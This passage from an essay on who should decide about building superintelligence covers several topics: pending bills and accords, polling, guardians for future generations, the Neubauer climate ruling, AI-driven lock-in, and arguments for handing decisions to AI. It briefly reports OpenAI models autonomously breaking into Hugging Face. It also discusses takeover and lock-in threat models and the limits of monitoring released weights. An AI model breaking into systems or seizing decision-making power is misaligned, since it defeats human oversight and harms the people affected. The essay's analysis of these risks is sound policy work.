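The same is true of the White House accord that President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Sharing models with the government before release is also voluntary under an executive order of June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

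Burnham took a different position on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that elected governments must shape AI's future. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham admitted that the world couldn't wait that long to act. He was responding partly to a letter in which the AI Security Institute found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

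| Proposal | Who would decide | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement | Scientists and the public | No legal force |
| Sobel's bill | Parliament, then officials | No government backing |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Congress, then a new department | Not passed |
| Amodei's essays | Companies under outside scrutiny and new laws | Proposals only |
| White House accord | Companies, with auditors | Signed but voluntary |
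| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | Planned for November 2027 |

In practice, developers in both countries can still decide for themselves whether to try to build a superintelligence.

### What the public wants

The main evidence on public opinion about superintelligence is a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% chose never, while 34% would allow development only after confirmation that it could be made safe and controlled. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

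The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This doesn't follow, because people who don't support fast, unregulated development may still want fast development with some rules, or may have no opinion. The institute published the poll with its own statement, so it had an interest in the result. The survey covered only one country and came before the AI break-ins of summer 2026.

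How pollsters ask the question also affects the results. In an early poll by the AI Policy Institute, 72% of Americans preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. When the pollsters gave more detail, 72% still wanted to slow down, but the share who wanted to speed up rose to 15%. When the AIMS survey asked instead about the current pace, 30% thought it was fine, 2.5% thought it was too slow and 19% were unsure, which leaves only about half who thought it was too fast.

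Support for caution appears under every wording. But respondents sacrifice nothing by agreeing with a pollster, and these results don't show how long people would wait for a cure or how much economic growth they would give up. More respondents made superintelligence conditional on safety than ruled it out, so the results also don't show that most people reject it outright.

### Rivals who will not wait

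A government might accept that everyone deserves a say and still argue that waiting for their consent is too dangerous. Trump has made beating China in AI a national priority, and said in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. If a dictatorship built a controllable superintelligence first, it might permanently impose its rule on people who had no say. For someone who fears this, waiting for the world's consent could leave the decision to a dictatorship, the kind of government least likely to seek that consent.

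Launching first reduces the risk only if it stops the rival from launching. Suppose a country thinks its own launch would carry a 10% risk of global catastrophe and its rival's 20%. If launching first stops the rival, the risk falls from 20% to 10%. If the rival launches anyway, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%, which is higher than the 20% risk if only the rival had launched. To prevent the rival's launch for good, the first country might need lasting power over the rival, which could be another form of lock-in. The rival can make the same argument with the numbers reversed.

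Andrea Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every country, including the one that built it. Miotti, whose organisation ControlAI drafted Sobel's bill, therefore wants a ban at home, with agreements and deterrence abroad. The argument is persuasive if nobody could control the system, but a government that expects to control it has less reason to hold back. Chinese leaders have at least publicly endorsed the aim of keeping AI under control. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping as saying that AI will "always remain under human control", though a Chinese spokesperson answered Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering". Neither remark is evidence that China would accept inspections.

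The danger from a rival country can justify acting without that country's consent, as self-defence does. It less clearly gives either country the right to risk the lives of people in Brazil or Nigeria, who threaten nobody.

### Slow governments and captured ones

British governments have promised a broad AI law for years without passing one. In a Lords debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer warned against repeating the history of the Online Safety Act and still discussing AI legislation seven years later. Some AI systems may be obsolete before a law about them takes effect.

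This slowness lets dangerous systems through if companies may release them until somebody forbids it, and holds up useful ones if companies need approval first. Requiring approval is therefore the safer default for systems that could cause a permanent loss, though it would be a poor rule for ordinary software. The peer proposed a short law that would require existing regulators to apply a few principles.

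Governments may also serve the companies they are supposed to regulate. Hunt complains that countries are desperately competing for AI companies' investment. In another Lords debate, in February 2026 (also on Parallel Parliament), a peer who said Britain was in a "global battle" over AI declared an interest as co-founder of an alliance of more than 200 AI firms. On the other side, a campaign group drafted Sobel's bill. Declaring such interests helps voters judge what they hear, but it doesn't remove the advantage of a company that controls the evidence about its own systems.

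In a statement from his Senate office, Sen. Bernie Sanders says his bill would take the decision from "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" and give it to the public. A new department could also fall under the industry's influence, or a president could use it to control the technology. These risks are a good reason to limit and divide the government's powers, but a weaker reason to leave the decision with companies, which voters can't remove.

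### Would broad consent stop useful technology?

People who acted without general approval have done a great deal of good. During a smallpox epidemic in Boston in 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston infected healthy people with matter from smallpox sores to give them a milder form of the disease. Most of the town's doctors opposed him, and officials told him to stop. About 2% of his patients died, compared with about 14% of people who caught smallpox naturally. A vote at the start would probably have prevented the inoculations.

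*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that such cases are typical. It also notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They accept that much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries tried to suppress them.

This is a strong objection to requiring consent for every new technology. But Boylston's patients chose the treatment, and everyone could see within months whether it worked. He did endanger others, because his patients could spread smallpox, but he could not have permanently harmed all of humanity. Societies have been able to learn from mavericks because they survived the ones who were wrong.

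A rule could therefore require broad agreement only for steps that might cause a very large and permanent loss, and leave people free to try almost everything else. Most medical uses of AI would need no special consent. Deciding which systems the rule covered would be the hard part. A developer that wanted to go ahead would have an incentive to call its system reversible, so someone else would have to make that judgement before release.

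## How can people who are not yet born be represented?

Whoever decides whether an AI system is safe to release will answer only to living people. People born in 2150 cannot vote, sue or bargain now. They also can't correct someone who claims to speak for them, as farmers can correct a lobbyist who misjudges what they want. And people in 2150 will disagree with one another, as people do today.

Many democracies have appointed representatives for future generations. Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, counted 25 such representatives in liberal democracies, and most of them can only advise. Others have gone to court on behalf of future generations, and researchers have tested whether voting or role-play makes groups leave more for their successors.

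### Commissioners and committees

In 2001, Israel's parliament created a Commissioner for Future Generations. Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, held the post for five years. He could review almost all draft laws, propose laws himself and demand documents from ministries. If he thought a bill would clearly affect future generations, the committee responsible had to hear his opinion, and he decided how long he needed to prepare it. Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, consider this equivalent to a power to suspend bills. This power put the most pressure on urgent budget laws.

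Shoham rarely used this power, and then only behind the scenes. *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), by the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development, quotes his explanation that delays risked "drawing antagonism from all sides". With at most four staff, his office launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 succeeded. Members of the Knesset still complained about the cost and the interference. One said the commission had failed to separate supplying facts from deciding what was morally good. The Knesset left the post empty after 2006 and abolished it in 2010.

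Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007 with even stronger powers. He could ask courts to halt an activity while they reviewed it, and could see companies' business secrets. Since 2012, under a new constitution, the holder of the post has been a deputy to the general ombudsman and needs the general ombudsman's approval to use the main powers.

The Welsh commissioner is weaker but has lasted longer. The Well-being of Future Generations Act 2015 requires public bodies to pursue seven long-term goals, and the commissioner can formally review how they do so. A body under review may reject any recommendation if it publicly explains why. The best-known success is the 2019 cancellation of a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport that the first commissioner had opposed. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports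 that the first minister called the Act instrumental in the decision, but also that its effect is hard to separate from other influences.

*Fit for the Future?* (2026), a report by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee, reviewed the Act's first ten years. The committee found good practice in places but no system-wide change. Commissioners had used their formal review power only twice, and campaigners told the committee that nobody had successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. One witness pointed out that the commissioner's office has about £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, or £1 for every £19,000. The committee wants the government to consider letting the commissioner start court cases. It also wants the parliament, rather than ministers, to fund the office eventually, because ministers could use the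 budget to put pressure on a commissioner who criticises them.

Finland's Committee for the Future, made up of members of parliament, dates from 1993 and became permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government publishes a report on long-term issues, and the committee responds. The committee does not normally work on bills, so it has few opportunities to block legislation.

| Body | Could it block a decision? | Could it delay one? | What happened to it |
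|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's commissioner | No | Yes, bills in practice | Abolished |
| Hungary's ombudsman | Only through the courts | Yes, during a court review | Reduced to a deputy's post |
| Wales's commissioner | No | No | Still exists, with mixed results |
| Finland's committee | No | No | Still exists |

*Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?* (Rose, 2024) compares eight independent guardians of future generations, four of which governments had dismantled. It concludes that guardians with real power "live dangerously" and that moderately strong ones last best. Eight cases can't establish a general law, and survival is a poor measure of success, since a body that never troubles anyone may last indefinitely. Israel and Hungary both created strong guardians, which some philosophers had doubted short-sighted politicians would ever do, but neither country kept its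 guardian.

The Israeli model has a further weakness for AI. Shoham's main power was to delay bills, which would not have stopped a company from releasing a dangerous system, because a release needs no new law. He could even have delayed a bill that restrained the company. His legal remit included technology but excluded foreign and security policy, which would have kept him out of decisions about military AI. Hungary's original model suits AI better, because a guardian who can ask a court to suspend an activity could try to stop a release until judges had examined the evidence.

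### How young Germans won a case about later freedom

The most important court ruling on burdens passed to later years is the German Federal Constitutional Court's climate decision of March 2021, usually called *Neubauer* after the activist Luisa Neubauer. Winter notes that the complainants were adults and minors, most of them in Germany and some in Bangladesh and Nepal. They challenged a 2019 law that required Germany to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 55% below their 1990 level by 2030 but included too little about what would happen afterwards.

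They argued, among other things, that the state had failed in its duty to protect their lives and health from climate change. They lost on this point because German courts give the legislature wide discretion over how to protect people, and step in only if it has done nothing or its measures are plainly inadequate.

They won on the argument that the law endangered their future freedom. The constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and the court read this as a duty to reach climate neutrality. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that each tonne permanently uses up part of what a country can emit under its temperature target. Government advisers had estimated Germany's remaining budget at 6.7 billion tonnes from 2020. The court found that the law would leave less than one billion tonnes after 2030, or about two years of emissions at the rate allowed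 in 2030.

Nearly everything people do, from heating their homes to travelling to work, still caused emissions. If Germany used up its emissions budget by the early 2030s, the state would have to restrict these activities suddenly and severely. The generous limits of the 2020s therefore threatened freedom in the 2030s. Krämer-Hoppe calls the result an "intertemporal guarantee of freedom" in *The Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the law violated fundamental rights because it lacked sufficient rules for cuts from 2031. The court gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set them. Within months, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65% and brought the date for climate neutrality forward to 2045.

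The complainants who won in the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) were defending their own later lives. The judges accepted that the state can also have an "objective duty" to protect future generations, which binds the state even though no unborn person has a right to enforce it. A complainant who was 15 in 2021 may be alive in 2090 and can stand in for people born in 2080, who will face much the same problems. Nobody alive today can do this for people harmed only after 2150.

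### Could the same argument work for AI?

The argument fits slow harms best. Suppose a government automates its hospitals, courts and tax offices and lets its staff lose the skills to run them. A young citizen could argue that the government must plan now to regain human control, because doing so in 2050 would otherwise mean shutting down essential services. But nobody has measured how much automation a country can adopt before it becomes irreversible, so judges would have no equivalent of a carbon budget. The German constitution also contains no duty to end dependence on AI comparable to the duty to reach climate neutrality.

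Causation would be harder to prove too. In *Neubauer*, the burden at issue was restrictions that the German state itself would have to impose, so the court didn't need to trace a particular flood to a particular power station. A complaint about loss of control over AI would have to connect a missing regulation to a company's decision, that decision to a future system's behaviour, and that behaviour to a permanent loss. If each of these three links had a 30% chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be less than 3%. That may be far too high a risk to accept, but courts usually require stronger evidence before finding that one party caused a harm.

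For a sudden catastrophe, complainants would have to rely mainly on the duty to protect life, the argument that failed in 2021. They might do better if a government had no safeguards at all against a danger its own scientists took seriously. German judges also accept that the state must consider reliable signs of serious or irreversible environmental damage even before the science is certain, and a court could extend this reasoning to other dangers.

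The judges also refused to excuse Germany on the ground that other countries emit more. This would be a useful precedent against governments that cite their rivals as a reason not to restrain AI, but it applies only partly. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that Germany avoids emitting reduces warming a little, whatever China does, whereas holding back an AI system may prevent no harm if a rival releases its own.

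### What international law adds

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change at the General Assembly's request. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry great weight because they interpret obligations that are binding. The judges unanimously concluded that states must take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating private companies. They used fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting these obligations, but did not treat it as a separate right that future people could sue to enforce.

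Under the opinion, a country that wants compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's breach of its duty of care and the damage, but a state can breach that duty without anyone proving that it caused a particular injury. This would help with AI, because the worst harms can't be undone and so must be prevented. However, the duty the judges applied concerns the environment, so a government could argue that it doesn't cover a system that takes control of computers but doesn't harm the climate.

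The UN Declaration on Future Generations (2024) is a political promise that member states adopted by consensus, and nobody can enforce it in court. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations (2023) have less official standing because legal scholars and human-rights experts wrote them, not governments. The Principles are presented as an interpretation of existing law, so their influence depends on whether judges and officials find them convincing. They protect people who do not yet exist but will, and they recognise no right to be born. They could therefore support a complaint about permanent tyranny, but not one on behalf of people who would never exist because of extinction.

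Averchenkova and colleagues think these three texts can help campaigners who want new institutions. About ten of the 13 national constitutions that mention climate change also make a commitment to future generations, but none of the 13 refers to a body that would represent those generations.

### Do people leave more for their successors if they vote?

In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), published in Nature, Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak tested how groups treat the groups that come after them. Each group of five had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20 and exchange them for money. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. The later groups were real participants, but they had no way to reward or punish the earlier ones.

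When each person decided how much to take, groups almost always destroyed the pool, although most people took no more than their fair share of 10. In other groups, each member proposed an amount and everyone received the median proposal. These groups consistently preserved the pool.

A simple calculation shows why voting helps. Suppose two-thirds of people want 10 units and the rest want 20. If each person takes what they want, the pool survives only if all five members of a group want 10, and the chance of that is (2/3)⁵, or 13%. Under median voting, three such members are enough, and the chance rises to 79%. The groups in Hauser et al.'s experiment did even better, partly because people willing to hold back if others did could now be sure that the others would.

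The same rule fails if restraint is less common. If only 40% of people were restrained, a group of five would preserve the pool 32% of the time. In an electorate of millions with the same attitudes, the selfish majority would win almost every vote. The experiment therefore supports voting as a way to restrain a greedy minority only where most people are already considerate.

Voting also worked only when it bound everyone. If three members agree to take 10 each and the other two, who are not bound, take 20 each, the total is 70 and the pool is lost. Even one unbound member taking 20 would push the total to 60. A national vote to restrain AI has the same weakness if developers elsewhere can go ahead.

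The participants were recruited online and played for small sums. They knew exactly how much they could take without destroying the pool, but nobody knows the equivalent limit for AI. The basic result is fairly reliable, though. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from Nature and Science with larger samples, and this was one of the 13 that replicated.

### Speaking as someone from the future

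Researchers in Japan have tried asking some participants to speak for future generations, an approach called Future Design that began with the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two co-authors had groups of three students choose between about $36 and $27. If a group chose the larger sum, both options fell by $9 for every later group, so taking the extra $9 would cost the next four groups $36 altogether.

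Groups of three chose the smaller, sustainable sum 28% of the time, but 60% of the time when one member was assigned to speak for later generations. The effect is large, but students who are told to represent the future can guess what the researchers hope to see. The stakes were also small compared with a lost job or a delayed medical treatment. In later field experiments in Bangladesh, rural groups chose the sustainable option more often than groups in the capital, so results from one university may not apply elsewhere.

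In 2015, the town of Yahaba in northern Japan asked four groups of residents to discuss real plans for its future. Two groups spoke from their present point of view, while the other two imagined that they were living in 2060. The groups had different priorities, so they met in pairs to agree on a joint list of measures. More than half of the measures they chose came from the groups that had imagined living in 2060. This suggests that residents can take such a role seriously and persuade their neighbours, although nobody can check whether they wanted what people in 2060 will want.

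Predicting what future people will need is easier when planning a town's water pipes than when making decisions about AI. People in 2060 will surely need clean water, but residents who imagine a world with superintelligence might picture either abundance or subjection. Imagining the future could make them care more about it without improving their predictions.

### Who checks the guardian?

Two honest guardians could disagree about whether to launch a superintelligence that would probably make people in 2200 much better off but might leave them under permanent tyranny. Both could say they were speaking for the people of 2200, but their advice would depend on their own attitudes to risk.

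Shoham's partial answer was to try to leave future generations the widest possible range of choices, and to oppose decisions that would severely limit it. This requires less guesswork than deciding what they will want. It works well against permanent tyranny and extinction, but less well when both options would rule out some choices, as in deciding whether to impose a lasting ban on superintelligence.

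Living minorities could also lose. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives 100 years, about 100 billion people will live during the next thousand years, 12 times as many as are alive now. A guardian with votes in proportion to those numbers would always outvote the living, including patients waiting for a cure. Even a single vote in parliament could decide a close contest in favour of people who bear none of the burden. Powers to ask questions, demand reasons and impose short delays are easier to justify, because elected politicians still make the final decision.

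Guardians might also use their role to advance their own politics in the name of future people. An environmentalist and an engineer could honestly disagree about whether future people would oppose nuclear power, each expecting them to share their own view. Averchenkova and colleagues report proposals to give panels of ordinary citizens a regular part in a guardian's work. Such panels would make it harder for a guardian to present personal opinions as the views of future people, although the panel members would still be people alive today.

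Another idea, from the philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli, needs no guardian. A minority of legislators, perhaps a third, could delay a bill that might seriously harm later generations until after the next election, or call a referendum on it. No parliament has tried this, and a party could abuse the power to block laws it disliked. The idea also has the reverse of the Israeli commissioner's weakness. Unless releasing a dangerous AI system required a vote, legislators could delay laws against the system but not the release itself.

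Existing bodies for future generations have mostly treated AI as something to study. In 2024 and 2025, for example, International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, held workshops in three regions where participants considered AI among other influences on the future of democracy. The European Union has had a commissioner for intergenerational fairness since 2024, but the post is part of the EU's executive, not an independent check on it. None of the AI bills and agreements compared earlier would give future generations a representative.

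A government that required approval for dangerous systems could add a guardian to the process. The guardian would need access to developers' safety evidence, just as Hungary's ombudsman had access to business secrets. The approving authority would have to answer objections publicly, as Welsh public bodies must. If the guardian thought a release could never be undone, they could ask a court to suspend it for a few months. Judging by the record in Israel and Hungary, politicians would be most tempted to remove the power to request a suspension once a guardian had used it against a popular or profitable system.

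## Which choices should be left open for later generations, and how?

Shoham wanted to leave later generations the widest possible range of choices. Past rulers who wanted to narrow those choices seldom succeeded for long, because they died, their officials disobeyed them, or a rival state defeated them. Advanced AI could remove these obstacles, so living people may be able to settle some questions for everyone who comes after them.

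### How AI could make a choice permanent

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work) might lock in features of society. They call a feature locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was in real doubt before then and much less in doubt afterwards. The feature itself may keep changing. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill asks whether the United States or China will dominate the world after superintelligence. Either country's government might change a great deal later, but which country won could still affect the whole future.

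Suppose a world government wants to make its constitution permanent. It trains an AI system to understand and enforce the constitution, and keeps copies in many places. Police and military robots obey the constitution and stop anyone from building robots that don't. As the enforcing systems learn and change, officials reload the original to check that the newer ones still interpret the constitution the same way. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant.

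Storing the values is the easy part. If ten copies each have an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, and technicians replace damaged copies every year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is one in 10²⁰. Over a million years, it is about one in 100 trillion. Real copies would not be fully independent, because a war could destroy several at once, but people have never had a comparably reliable way to preserve their intentions.

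Unlike human enforcers, AI enforcers might never grow old, lose faith in the cause or take pity on the people they guard. MacAskill imagines Stalin training close imitations of himself and putting one in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army.

To last, such a regime would also need to be safe from overthrow by outside rivals. This could happen if one country gained a decisive lead in AI, or if defence became so much easier than attack that everyone kept the territory they already held. Two powers could also sign a treaty that AI systems enforced on both of them, if each could verify what the other's systems would do.

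Lock-in could happen even without a tyrant. If people could choose the preferences of the AI systems they built, and eventually of their own children, each generation might agree with the one before. Some people might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could change their religious or political beliefs.

MacAskill thinks rulers could reach lock-in in steps. Leaders who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If each step had a 10% chance of failing, the regime would almost certainly fail eventually, but it would have a 35% chance of completing ten steps, which would take more than 10,000 years. If the chance of failure started at 10% and halved with each step, the regime would have an 81% chance of lasting forever.

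Sceptics reply that societies have always changed, so the effects of present choices should fade. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles, and that death, invention and conquest caused much of the change in the past but could stop doing so. But he has no example of a society that has settled. His argument also assumes that developers can align AI with a complicated set of values. If they can't, they can't use AI to make a chosen constitution permanent, although they might lock in something nobody chose. MacAskill says he isn't confident, but guesses that about a third of the variance in how good the future might be will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

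He also doubts that extinction is as special as many longtermists believe. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of space. If both chances were exactly half, there would be a one-in-four chance that this part of space stayed empty. That wouldn't comfort anyone who cares about humanity in particular, but if those other civilisations would be about as good as ours, it weakens the argument that survival matters far more than what the survivors do.

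It is less clear what anyone should do about lock-in. MacAskill lists possible actions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), but warns that they are not deeply vetted.

### Should permanent choices wait?

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes that humanity should first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take time for a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill similarly favours a world that stays open to many moral views and locks in none of them early. Both writers have in mind how often people have been wrong about morality. Slavery seemed normal to most people in many past societies, and it would be surprising if the present had no comparable blind spots.

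In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, advised AI developers not to lock in their own values, or those of their company, country or century. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. Soares expects that a few people will have to use advanced AI to stop others from destroying the world with it, because governments are not dealing with the problem. He thinks those few should end the emergency and then leave the larger questions to some process in which values can go on changing.

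He is reassured that the serious alignment researchers he knows of don't want to shape the future to their own preferences. This is weak evidence, because other people may be in charge when the time comes. A group that could stop everyone else from building dangerous AI could also keep that power, and outsiders would have only the group's word that it planned to give the power up.

Leaving a choice open is also worthwhile only if later people are likely to choose well. Suppose people today could lock in a decent future worth 60. If they left the choice open, later generations would reach a future worth 100 with probability *p* and one worth 0 otherwise. Waiting would be better only if *p* were above 60%, or above 80% if the bad future were worth −100. People who care most about preventing extreme suffering therefore find postponement hard to accept, because later generations could choose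 torture.

But every regime can argue that leaving values open is reckless. MacAskill observes that it could seem so to a democrat who feared fascism, and also to a fascist who feared democracy. If people could lock in their values whenever they felt sure of them, the future would depend on who gained power first.

Someone would also have to enforce the delay. If one country settled distant planets or redesigned its citizens' minds while the others reflected, its choices would prevail. The economist Robin Hanson objected to the long reflection in 2021 partly because it would need something like a strong world government to hold everyone back. Such a government might entrench itself, and if the chance of that were 2% in each decade, the total chance would be 18% after a century and 87% after a thousand years. Postponing a few particular steps for a limited time therefore seems much safer than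 halting everything until people have finished thinking.

### What may one generation bind another to?

Thomas Jefferson argued against binding later generations in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it but do not own it. From mortality tables, he calculated that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. The people who made a law would then no longer be a majority, so he thought that every law and constitution should expire after that time. He did not think a power to repeal laws was enough, because factions and corrupt assemblies could keep the majority from using it.

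Madison replied in February 1790 that later generations also benefit from what earlier ones pay for, as when a country borrows to fight off a conqueror. He argued that if governments ended on a fixed date, factions would fight over what came next, and nobody could be sure of their property as the date approached. He thought that people who could repeal a law but left it in force had tacitly agreed to it.

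Madison's argument about consent works only while repeal is possible. If an AI system enforced a law that nobody could change, people's silence would not show that they consented. Longer lives would also extend Jefferson's 19-year limit, which he based on the time it takes for half the adults alive at one time to die. At the death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, that would take about 970 years.

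Most countries take a middle course and make some rules harder to change than others. Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that would remove its protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. The US Constitution used the same device to protect the slave trade, barring any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of slaves. Congress banned the imports from the first day it was allowed to, so the expiry date limited the damage. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment to protect slavery in the states forever, but too few states ratified it.

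People alive today have the best case for entrenching what later generations need in order to choose for themselves, such as free elections, free speech and the power to remove their rulers. Entrenching these isn't neutral, because it disappoints anyone who wants a permanent religious state. But those people would still be free to persuade others, a freedom that permanent religious rule would deny to everyone else.

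Whether later generations can undo a choice also depends on how it is entrenched. Germans could replace even the Basic Law, because its enforcement depends on judges, police officers and voters. Madison doubted that written limits on power, which he called "parchment barriers", would be enough. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, shares Kulveit and colleagues' worry that citizens will lose their bargaining power once states no longer need them as soldiers or taxpayers. An AI system that enforced basic rights might protect citizens, but nobody could correct its mistakes. As a compromise, a country could build military systems that refuse orders to suspend elections, and allow a large elected majority to revise the systems' instructions in public.

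### Should reflective AI systems decide?

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He opposes locking in present values and wants systems that reason carefully about ethics and change their minds for good reasons.

He thinks AI systems could become wiser and kinder than any person, and could keep up when events moved too fast for people. He thinks letting them only advise would not be enough, because people would reject their advice where it differed most from what they already believed. For example, he expects most people would ignore a superintelligence that told them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. He compares giving people a veto to letting a beginner overrule a chess champion.

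He would hand over power to AI systems only if developers had strong evidence that the systems had no hidden aims. The systems would also have to be excellent at philosophy, have consistent preferences and make good decisions in less important roles, such as running a company. If the handover came early, he would want a legal process for taking power back. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of space.

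His case relies on his guess that a world run by a compromise among reasonable moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steered would have less than a tenth of that. If he is right, a handover with even a 1% chance of reaching the best world would be better than not steering, as long as failure had zero value rather than negative value. Much of the difference comes from the vast numbers of happy digital minds that could live in distant space. Many people who hold a person-affecting view would see far less to gain, and anyone who thought failure might bring enormous suffering would want much better odds.

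The chess comparison is also misleading, because anyone can check who won a game. In a follow-up, *Can AI do philosophy?*, Adelstein concedes that people generally can't verify the answers to philosophical questions. He suggests asking philosophers whether AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans. Philosophers could judge how well a system argued, but they disagree about the questions it would be answering. If it reached a strange conclusion, they might not be able to tell whether it had found a truth that people had missed or made a mistake.

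He replies to the objection that a handover is irreversible by arguing that leaving people in charge could be irreversible too, since human rulers have locked in bad institutions for long periods. But a handover would be harder to reverse. People who kept control could still hand it over a century later, while a legal right to take power back would be of little use against an AI government that controlled every weapon and never grew old. Human rulers with obedient AI systems might be just as hard to remove, which is a reason to prevent that kind of rule too.

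One proposal is to give digital minds the vote. If they have experiences that matter morally, excluding them might be a serious injustice. But a company could then gain a million votes by making a million copies of one mind.

Other writers want people to make these decisions themselves. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, argues in *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* (2026) that AI can recognise patterns but can't decide what kind of future is worth building. He may be wrong about what AI can do, since current systems already give reasoned answers to moral questions. His stronger point is that democracy requires people to work through such questions together. Adelstein, however, finds it plausible that taking part matters only because it leads to good decisions, and testing AI systems couldn't settle that disagreement.

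Ball takes a similar side in *The Silent Consensus*, a lecture published by OpenAI, where he attacks the unspoken assumption that humans will lose their primacy. According to *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* in The Harvard Salient, a student magazine, he argued that humans should stay in charge because they built civilisation. The reviewer agreed with the conclusion but complained that Ball never explained what human control was for. One answer is that people need control to correct mistakes, including moral ones, which they can do without being wiser than the machines.

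### Releasing a model's weights

These arguments support a practical routine for irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

| | Model on the developer's servers | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer withdraw it? | Yes | No |
| Can users remove its safeguards? | Sometimes | Yes, with some skill |
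| Can outsiders study how it works? | Only in part | Yes |
| What if the developer closes? | Users lose access | Users keep their copies |

There is a strong case for releasing model weights. A hospital with its own copy of a model doesn't have to send patients' records to a company, and researchers can look for faults that the developer missed. Wide access also makes it harder for one company or government to dominate, which reduces one danger of lock-in. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. Hugging Face distributes open models, so he has an interest in promoting openness. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little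 evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks.

A decision-maker should first identify the step that can't be undone. For model weights, this is the first download by someone the developer can't control. This can happen before any official decision if thieves copy the weights from a badly protected server. In a hospital that slowly comes to depend on AI, the step might be the retirement of the last person who can do the work by hand.

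The next task is to write down what evidence would stop the release, before the developer announces a date or promises anything to investors. Testers should try the model with its safeguards removed, because some users will remove them. They should also compare it with models that anyone can already download, since only the added danger counts against release. OpenAI proposes common thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before going beyond each one. Perplexity reflects general ability, so it can't show whether a particular model would help someone make a weapon. OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can monitor the model. Monitoring would offer little protection once the weights were public, because a developer can't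 watch copies on other people's computers.

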